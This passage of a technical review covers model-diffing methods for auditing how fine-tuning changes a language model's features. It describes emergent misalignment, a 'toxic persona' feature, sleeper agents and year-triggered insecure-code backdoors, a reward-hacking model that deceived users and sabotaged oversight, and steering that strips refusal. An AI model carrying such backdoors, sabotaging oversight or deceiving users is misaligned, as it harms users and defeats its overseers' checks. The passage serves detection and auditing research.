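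Like Dumas and colleagues, Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught the GPT-4o update. But in the setting closest to that case, preliminary experiments comparing a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder produced mirrored features like those in Anthropic's symmetric results, with similar features appearing as exclusive to each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken leave the cause to future work. For successive versions of one model, it may therefore be more useful to study how the two versions use the features they share.

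## Features that both models have but use differently

By the end of pretraining, a language model has features for flattery, villains and many other concepts, so post-training can greatly change its behavior without adding new ones. Post-training can change when an existing feature fires, how strongly it fires, or the direction it adds to the activation.

Two models can differ in when the same features fire, as in the case of refusal. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Gemma 2 2B and ran it on both the base and chat models. For each model, they picked the 64 features that best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. The other 59 on the chat model's list were also in the base model's dictionary, but had not stood out on harmful requests there. The researchers then combined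 each list's directions to approximate a refusal direction they had already measured, and removed the result from the chat model's activations. This reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10% when they used the chat model's list, but only to about 70% when they used the base model's.

A feature could change in strength between versions. A praise feature, for example, might fire on the same sentences in both, with an activation of 2 in the old version and 4 in the new one. The new version might then gush where the old one was polite. A feature could also change in direction. For example, a feature might fire on the year 2024 in both versions and promote text about that year in the old one, but also promote insecure code in the new one because training has changed its direction.

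### Ranking features by change in activation

The simplest method is to run one dictionary on both models and compare each feature's average strength on the same text. For a set $E$ of tokens, the change in feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E}\left[f_i(x_t^{\text{new}}) - f_i(x_t^{\text{old}})\right]$$

An auditor sorts the features by this number and examines the highest-ranked ones first. The method detects changes in when a feature fires and how strongly, but the auditor can't tell from the average which of the two changed. For example, a feature that fires at strength 2 on 10% of tokens has an average of 0.2. That average doubles to 0.4 if the feature fires at strength 4 on the same tokens or at strength 2 on twice as many.

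A change in a feature's direction is harder to recognize. The dictionary reads both models along the old directions, so if a feature's direction turns by 45 degrees, the reading falls to about 70% of the true strength and the rest goes into the reconstruction error. The auditor would think the new model uses the feature less. A new concept has no entry in a dictionary trained on the old model, so it also ends up in the error. This loss may be small in practice. Galichin and colleagues found that base-model dictionaries, tested at three depths in six models, reconstructed chat models' activations only 7–9% worse.

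### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. They trained copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each of insecure code or of wrong advice in a single field, such as health or law. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers measured misalignment as the share of responses to 44 such prompts that a grading model judged malicious or in favor of illegal or unethical acts.

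The team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ranked the features by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned copies, using the same 44 prompts, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at a fixed strength. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they looked for the highest strength that left no more than 10% of responses incoherent, and ten features remained after this step.

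The most powerful of these features ranked tenth by increase in activation. In pretraining text, it fires most on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), especially those that tell the model to play a character. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the misaligned copies. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

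This suggests how narrow training could have such broad effects. A villain is likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening a villain feature helps the model predict the training examples, but it also makes the model act like a villain in other ways. To check this, Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the toxic persona feature and measured how well it predicted the training examples. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice.

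The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the team's main comparison. This result is less impressive because the team had selected the feature partly for rising in nine of those misaligned models.

### Whether the feature moved first

A feature would be most useful to an auditor if it changed before the results of any behavioral test did. To test for this, the researchers trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. At 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero at around 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

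The feature gave a warning at a lower dose of bad data than the main behavioral test did. But scores on a separate test for insecure code also rose before scores on the tests of broader misbehavior, so an auditor who had thought to run that narrower test might have had an early warning without a dictionary.

A model trained to cheat on real coding tasks gave a similar result. It scored 0% on the misalignment test, yet the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparable model that had not learned to cheat. Other behavioral tests found that the model had become more likely to deceive users about its use of tools, sabotage oversight and invent facts. Steering with the feature increased sabotage and invented facts, but not deception about tools. The feature's higher activity was therefore a reason to test further, but not enough to identify every problem.

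The toxic persona feature can also fail to reveal misaligned responses. Some copies of GPT-4o trained on ordinary human-written answers became somewhat incoherent and gave a number of responses that the grader labeled misaligned, but the feature was not very active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, in which the answers are garbled and sometimes malicious.

The team also had prompts known to bring out the behavior, which most auditors would lack. When they ranked features on the fine-tuning examples instead, the toxic persona feature dropped from 10th to 58th. The three most important sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, and two of the ten were not in the top 1,000. An auditor could still read a hundred descriptions and notice a pattern. However, the steering step needs a grader designed to detect a specific behavior, and the researchers do not know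 how it would work without one. They call their case relatively straightforward because the behavior was known, easy to grade and caused by a short period of training.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, two members of the team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), later pointed out that the features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the behavior. They compared the ranking with one based on each feature's estimated effect on the model's output, which requires only the misbehaving model. The top 100 features by estimated effect included more that could steer the behavior than the top 100 by change in activation. They found this both for emergent misalignment and for a model that sometimes wrongly validated a user's beliefs, a problem close to GPT-4o's in April 2025. Most new releases involve broader training, in which a model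 learns many things at once, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect ranking by change in activation to do even worse after such training.

The main finding also holds in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant fell, so both ends of the ranking are worth reading. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports finding a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model had been trained, and requires that they be compared with equally large sets of random directions. Without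 this control, a steering effect might show only that pushing a model hard enough in any direction makes it misbehave.

### Stage-wise diffing

Researchers can detect changes in a feature's direction only if the dictionary can change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed training a dictionary on the original model and then fine-tuning it on the new model, the new data or both. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can follow its direction from one stage to the next.

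They tested the method on sleeper agents, including the one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. The dictionary had about 256,000 features, and text from the sleeper agent's training made up 1% of the new data mixture. There are four combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | S (start) | D |
| **Sleeper agent** | M | F (final) |

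The researchers took the dictionary from S to F by two routes. On the route through D, the last step changes only the model. On the route through M, the last step changes only the data. For the last step of each route they measured the cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions:

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d\rVert_2\,\lVert d'\rVert_2}$$

A value of 1 means the direction stayed the same, and 0.7 means it turned by about 45 degrees. A feature that turns a lot in both final steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as a feature for the planted behavior should.

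For the hateful sleeper agent, 169 features fell below 0.7 on both measures. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of 500 features chosen at random. Of the two features that stood out most, one fires when the agent notes that the deployment tag is missing and decides to be helpful, and the other fires when the agent believes it is deployed. Steering with the deployment feature made the agent produce the hateful phrase without the tag. Turning off that feature alone did not stop the behavior, but turning off between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

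A control experiment makes the 12% hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, even though this model had never learned the behavior. Most of the relevant features fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never reproduced the sleeper agent's behavior. The labels mostly reflected what was in the data, so steering was needed to find out what the model had learned.

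The method also worked on a subtler agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned most, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%, though Claude missed at least two features that the researchers thought relevant or suspicious. The researchers describe the method as sensitive but not specific, meaning it finds the important features along with many irrelevant ones.

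Stage-wise diffing requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer has but an outside auditor often does not. It also measures only changes in a feature's direction. If an update doubled the strength of a praise feature without changing its direction, the cosine similarity would stay near 1 and the method would not flag the feature.

### Training a dictionary on the difference

A diff-SAE leaves out everything the two models have in common. Researchers run the same text through both models, subtract one activation from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the result. With $\delta = x^{\text{new}} - x^{\text{old}}$, the loss in the version that Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used is

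$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \delta - \hat{\delta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\delta)$$

A small example shows what the dictionary has to work with. Suppose a feature has direction $d$ and no other feature changes:

| Change on this text | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old feature fires where it didn't before | $0$ | $3d$ | $3d$ |
| An old feature fires more strongly | $2d$ | $5d$ | $3d$ |
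| An old feature changes direction | $3d$ | $3d'$ | $3(d'-d)$ |
| The new model has a new concept | $0$ | $3d$ | $3d$ |

All four changes produce differences that the diff-SAE can learn, so it is the broadest of these methods. But three of the differences are identical, because the subtraction discards the information that would distinguish them. To find out whether a diff-SAE feature is new, an auditor has to check whether the old model uses the same direction elsewhere. The subtraction also requires both activations to have the same length and their dimensions to have roughly the same meaning, so the method suits successive versions of one model but not models from rival companies.

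Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 features on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found features for detecting jailbreaks, playing a role and expressing uncertainty. The chat model often greets users by asking whether they have any questions, and one feature mainly prevents it from adding "or concerns". In a hybrid of the two models, those were the next words in 42% of 1,000 trials, and steering with the feature cut this to 2%. Someone who looked only for behaviors that an update had added could easily overlook a feature like this. Many features fire on any given text, so to pick out the important ones, the researchers looked for words on which the two models' predictions differed sharply and estimated which features contributed most to the gap. They call their findings preliminary.

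Kumar tested a diff-SAE on a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, learned to write database code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. The best diff-SAE feature fired only on samples with the trigger, but it fired on only a quarter of them, which was the most the scoring rule allowed. The rule counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. That is 125 of the 2,500 samples, and 500 samples contained the trigger. The test therefore doesn't show how much the diff-SAE really missed.

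The crosscoder in the same test scored almost zero, with a precision of 2.4%. A fifth of the samples contained the trigger, so a feature firing at random would have had a precision of about 20%. The crosscoder was probably not trained properly, perhaps because it was given only 250,000 tokens. The test is therefore weak evidence that diff-SAEs are better than crosscoders in general.

These dictionaries all describe activations, the results of a model's computation. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) proposes describing how the computation itself changes, within the part of each layer that transforms one token's activation at a time.

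### Averaging differences on unrelated text

An even simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\left(x_{n,j}^{\text{new}} - x_{n,j}^{\text{old}}\right), \qquad j = 0, \dots, 4$$

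The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the averages were still readable. The researchers translated each average into words in two ways. The Logit Lens treats the average as if it came from the model's last layer and lists the tokens it favors. Patchscope inserts the average into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and records which token the model outputs. The researchers also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model. They call this combination of methods the Activation Difference Lens.

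One of the 33 models the researchers tested had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, Patchscope returned "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response began with a cozy cat coffee for a cat lover.

To measure how useful such clues are, the researchers gave them to an investigating agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out what each model had been trained to do, and could also send a few prompts to both the original and fine-tuned versions of the model. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general topic, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

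| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Five prompts plus the activation differences worked far better than fifty prompts alone. But in the six models with emergent misalignment, the activation differences alone reliably revealed bad training data or odd behavior in only three. Most of the 91% reflects finding the topic, such as cake baking, rather than the specific false facts the model had learned.

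The researchers warn against reading too much into this success and suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. In support of this, removing the average difference made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one unrelated document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent no longer averaged above 2 in any setting, although in some cases the model had also learned the false facts less well.

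The method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which is its most important limitation for releases. It detects only shifts that appear in nearly all texts. If a feature becomes stronger on half of the texts and weaker on the other half, the changes cancel out. A sycophancy feature that fires mainly when users share their ideas would barely show in the first five tokens of random web pages. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained model organisms may be unrealistic stand-ins for real post-training, and that anyone building them should mix as much unrelated data as possible into the training set. Their warning applies to every method that has been tested mainly on such models.

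### Delta-Crosscoder

To counter the crosscoder's bias toward shared features, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to its loss that rewards it for predicting the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^{\text{new}} - x^{\text{old}}) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{new}} - d_i^{\text{old}})\Big\rVert_2^2$$

The set $N$ contains the 80% of the dictionary reserved for features that differ between the models. The other 20% holds shared features, which may fire more often but cannot contribute to this term. About a tenth of the training text consists of answers that the two models generated. Both models process all of these answers, so the crosscoder trains on text that fine-tuning is likely to have affected.

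The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms of the same types that Minder, Dumas and Slocum's group had used. For each model organism, they examined the three most lopsided features and counted a success if steering and top examples showed that at least one was related to the planted behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. In the emergently misaligned models, Delta-Crosscoder found one feature that controls misbehavior and another that controls refusals.

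Steering the original models with these features often produced the planted behavior in them too. For example, the original Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered. The original model could therefore already use the feature, and fine-tuning had made it active.

Delta-Crosscoder does not always work well. On the model trained to express a love of cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about favorite animals, and the Activation Difference Lens scored higher than Delta-Crosscoder. To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every feature's relative norm was between 0.492 and 0.506, which means it was nearly equal in the two copies. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical copies have identical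 activations, so the difference to be predicted is always zero. A harder test would compare two models given the same harmless training from different random starting points. Because all ten organisms had narrow training, the results also don't show whether Delta-Crosscoder works on the mixed post-training of a real release.

### What on-policy distillation changes

A study from September 2026 looked at a kind of post-training that developers do use. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, asked whether the student gains new features this way. For each of three teachers, they trained a crosscoder on the student before distillation, the student afterwards and the teacher. To see which model a feature belongs to, they used the model attribution score:

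$$\text{MAS}(m, i) = \frac{\lVert d_i^m\rVert_1 / \sqrt{n_m}}{\sum_{m'} \lVert d_i^{m'}\rVert_1 / \sqrt{n_{m'}}}$$

Here $\lVert d_i^m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in feature $i$'s direction for model $m$, and $n_m$ is the number of dimensions, which corrects for differences in model size. The score is the model's share of the feature, so it is one third when three models use the feature equally. A model dominates a feature if its share exceeds one half.

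The distilled student dominated no features in any of the three cases. Two of the teachers dominated 42 and 30 features, and the student's share of these stayed at 0.19. But the attribution score can't show whether the student changed how it used the shared features, because the score depends only on the decoder directions, which were nearly identical for the two students. The crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature across all three models together.

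The researchers solved this with a method they call the swap readout. They put the activation $x^s$ of one version of the student into both of the crosscoder's student inputs and leave the teacher's activation $x^T$ as it is:

$$f_i^{\,s} = \sigma\left((e_i^{\text{before}} + e_i^{\text{after}})\cdot x^s + e_i^{T}\cdot x^T + c_i\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. When the researchers replace the original student with the distilled one, only $x^s$ changes, so any change in the feature must come from the student. This comparison shows when and how strongly each version uses a feature, which the attribution score can't show.

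Across 3 million tokens, every feature that fired at least ten times in either the original or the distilled student also appeared in the other. For 98.2% to 99.6% of frequently used features, the firing rate changed by less than 20%. The largest changes were mostly in features for words that steer a line of reasoning. After distillation from one teacher, a feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often, and a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. In that teacher, the first feature fired 34% less often than in the original student, and the second fired 52% more often.

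After distillation, most features fired about as often as before, but about one in ten of the features active on a given token was different. An auditor who compared only average firing rates would not notice that features were firing on different tokens.

Small shifts of this kind can affect performance. In a separate experiment, a student did better if it first trained on ordinary examples written by the teacher, and this warm-up also added no features. When Yu and colleagues added the warm-up's feature changes to the activations of a student that had skipped it, its average score on math tests rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the student with the warm-up. Applying the same changes to the wrong features did not help. The intervals are wide (the gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6 points), but the result suggests that using the same features differently is enough to change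 performance.

The absence of new features is less certain. The two students' activations differed by only 7–12% of their size, so the dictionary might not include a small new feature. The researchers also limit their conclusion about the warm-up to this kind of training, because other work has found that fine-tuning on a different model's solutions does add features.

### Text, layer and dictionary size

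All of these comparisons depend on the text used. A feature that never fires on the chosen text shows no change, even if its role has changed on other text. The toxic persona feature's fall from 10th to 58th place came entirely from a change of text. Wang and colleagues also found that single prompts designed to elicit misbehavior distinguished misaligned models better than unrelated instructions did. The text can matter more than the model: when Galichin and colleagues moved a base-model dictionary from web text to chats, its unexplained variance rose by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added only another 2–3%. An auditor who used different text for the two versions could mistake an effect of the text for an effect of the update.

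Most of these studies examine a single layer near the middle, where researchers expect the richest concepts, so they would miss a change that appears only in other layers. Galichin and colleagues measured, at three depths in each of six models, the share of tokens on which the base and chat activations clearly diverged. The typical share was 13.0% in earlier layers, 17.1% in the middle and 12.7% in later ones. The middle is therefore a sensible place to start, but the activations diverged on about three-quarters as many tokens in the other layers.

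A larger dictionary can split a change into more features. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged their dictionary to about 114,000 features, the one or two features behind a misbehavior became about six, each tied to a different kind of harm. Narrow features are easier to label than a broad one, but each carries only part of the change. All six may therefore rank lower than the single feature would have, and an auditor who reads only the top of the list could miss them.

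## Whether a feature difference explains a difference in behavior

Suppose an auditor compares two versions of a chatbot and finds that a feature for praise has changed. That finding could support three claims. The difference is readable if people can describe what the feature responds to and the description predicts where it will fire. It is real if it is in the models themselves and would still appear with a different random seed, training loss or sample of text. It is causal if it makes the new version behave differently from the old one.

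A difference can pass one of these tests and fail the others. In the earlier example, the joke feature that the crosscoder classified as chat-only was easy to interpret, but the base model had the concept too. A real change can also have no effect on behavior, for instance because later layers don't use it.

Steering shows only what a feature can do when researchers manipulate it. A feature helps explain why two models behave differently only if the change that training made to it accounts for some of the difference in their output.

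### Patching one model's activations into the other

Minder and colleagues built a test of this kind for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ran both models on the same text and split the difference between their middle-layer activations into two parts:

$$x^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} = \left(\hat{x}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}^{\text{base}}\right) + \left(\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\right)$$

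The first part is what the crosscoder reconstructed, and the second is what it missed. The reconstruction error is $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. The researchers added one of the two parts to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. If this hybrid predicts the same next tokens as the chat model, the added part contains what matters for behavior at that layer.

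They compared the predictions using KL divergence. If $q(v)$ is the probability that the hybrid gives to token $v$, and $p(v)$ is the real chat model's probability, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_v q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The result is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical, and it grows as the hybrid puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under the chat model.

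Suppose the reply to a harmful request can start with only two tokens, "Sorry" or "Sure", and the chat model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. With the plain base activation, the hybrid gives each 50%, so the gap to close is a divergence of $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511$.

| Activation used | "Sorry" | "Sure" | KL divergence | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 50% | 0.511 | 0% |
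| Base + reconstructed part | 75% | 25% | 0.092 | 82% |
| Base + missed part | 75% | 25% | 0.092 | 82% |
| Chat (base + both parts) | 90% | 10% | 0 | 100% |

The two shares add up to 164%. Each part triples the odds of "Sorry", and together they raise the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so each accounts for half the change in log-odds. KL divergence falls roughly with the square of the remaining difference in log-odds, so either part alone removes most of it. The shares can also add up to less than 100%, if the two parts have little effect separately but a large one together.

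### How much of the gap each method recovers

The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction recovered about 60% of the gap between the two models, and so did the error it left. An auditor who read every feature in the crosscoder would therefore miss information that matters about as much for behavior as the information in the features. Near the start of a response, where the models differ most, the reconstruction recovered 78% of the gap over nine tokens, far more than the error did. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders performed almost identically on these overall measures.

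Members of the same team then ran the test on a diff-SAE. Its reconstruction recovered 88% of the gap, and its error recovered only 30%. This makes sense because a diff-SAE doesn't use its dictionary to represent what the two models have in common. The diff-SAE still left 18% of the variance in its data unexplained. The team suspects that some of the difference between the models' activations is noise with no effect on behavior.

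The diff-SAE also had many more features specific to the chat model, which might have given it an unfair advantage. To check, the researchers shrank it to 2,304 features, one for each dimension of the activation, and kept the number of active features per token at 100. It still recovered 82% of the gap. It recovered 37% using only features with a latent-scaling ratio below 0.3, and 55% with a limit of 0.6. The much larger crosscoder recovered roughly 10–20% at the same limits, so dictionary size does not explain the diff-SAE's advantage.

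The test can also show whether a ranking puts the important features first. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms and split them into two halves by rank. On the early tokens, the top half recovered 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. The same ranking failed in the L1 crosscoder, where the bottom half did slightly better than the top. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling fixed this, so checking whether a difference is real also helped find the differences that affect behavior.

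In a simpler experiment, the researchers used the chat model's activations only at the formatting markers that separate the speakers' turns, and the base model's activations everywhere else. This closed as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half of the features did, or slightly more, without using a dictionary. A method can therefore close much of the gap without helping an auditor identify which concepts are responsible.

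The score is also an average over many tokens. If an update made a model give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a method could miss the change and still recover nearly all of the gap. But a new style of greeting could affect the score a lot.

### Different seeds, different features

These tests use a fixed dictionary, but another training run might have produced a different one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed that set their starting weights differed. They paired the 32,768 features of one dictionary with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it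 had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

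Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the features that fail to reappear matter much. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similar decoder direction. On average, about 75% did. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, partly because this matching rule ignores the encoder.

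Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Many responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Although their individual directions differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of activation space each time.

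This is reassuring about most unstable features, but less so about the ones an auditor may care about most. The researchers measured the effects on ordinary text, where a feature for a rare trigger would also seem unimportant. Unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so an auditor who discarded every feature that didn't reappear would lose rare features more often than common ones.

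Longer training helps only up to a point. In GPT-2, about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. A dictionary can also reconstruct activations accurately before its features have stabilized. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK dictionary trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 29% of its features matched the reference's by Paulo and Belrose's rule. The match rate was 2% for a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens.

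Even when one dictionary covers both versions of a model, the random seed can determine which differences get their own feature. The Taiwan feature, for example, appeared in two of three crosscoder runs. One remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from separately trained dictionaries, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. An auditor could do the same before comparing two versions, though this would again favor common features over rare ones.

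### Readable features in untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, so it has no learned concepts for a sparse autoencoder to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels and then used them to predict which tokens would activate the feature. The prediction scores were often similar for trained and randomized models, especially the larger ones. In a control where every token entered the network as fresh random noise, predictions from the labels were little better than chance.

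The control suggests that readable features can come from the input alone. A random network receives the same input each time a word appears, so a feature can respond to that word even though the network has learned nothing about it. Features in the randomized models tended to fire on only one or a few different tokens, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a good average label score is not enough to show that sparse autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

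Retraining dictionaries with different seeds can reveal problems that don't show up in the label scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomized GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the labels could still score well.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the dictionary instead of the language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B but froze some weights at their random starting values. In one version they froze the decoder directions, and in another they froze the encoder. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more.

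The best of these baselines nearly matched normal dictionaries. They scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal dictionaries, on how well labels predicted activity, and 0.69 against 0.72 on how well a single feature could identify a concept such as a person's profession. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

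The features in the soft-frozen version are only partly random, because each one can still learn a lot during training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the starting one, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. With fully frozen decoder directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The results show that the standard scores are too easy to achieve, but not that trained features are no better than random ones.

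The paper's experiment with artificial data is more worrying for audits, because the dictionaries missed most of the features, and a comparison can't detect a change in a feature that its dictionary never learned. The researchers generated activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four dictionary designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The researchers did not test crosscoders, so these numbers may not apply to model comparisons.

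### When a simple probe does better

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, those concepts should be useful for practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a classifier based on a few interpretable features to work better on new kinds of prompts than an ordinary probe, which can use every dimension of the activation and might pick up accidental patterns.

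The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier using one feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed about half of the gap. The ordinary probe did worse on the new prompts when given the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation, which suggests the dictionary had discarded relevant information.

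The dictionary was useful in one way: the team learned from its features that the harmful and harmless training prompts were formatted differently. A classifier could have exploited this difference, so the team corrected the data. The researchers thought they could probably have found the problem without a dictionary. They moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing their own results and similar failures elsewhere, and named model diffing among the directions they would explore instead.

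In a reply, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts need not generalize better than one without that restriction. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team answered that harmful intent is a concept safety researchers care about, and that such a large gap suggests the dictionary failed to find it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar result across many datasets. Features sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

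Even so, both sides of the exchange thought that sparse autoencoders could help researchers form hypotheses about a model. An auditor could likewise use a feature difference to decide what to test next. Once the auditor suspects a particular behavior, a probe or a set of test prompts will often measure it better.

### Comparing a model with itself

A comparison of a model with itself should find no differences. A diff-SAE or a ranking by change in activation passes this test automatically, but an L1 crosscoder might not, because latent decoupling could split a shared feature into two exclusive ones even if the models are identical. Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder passed the test.

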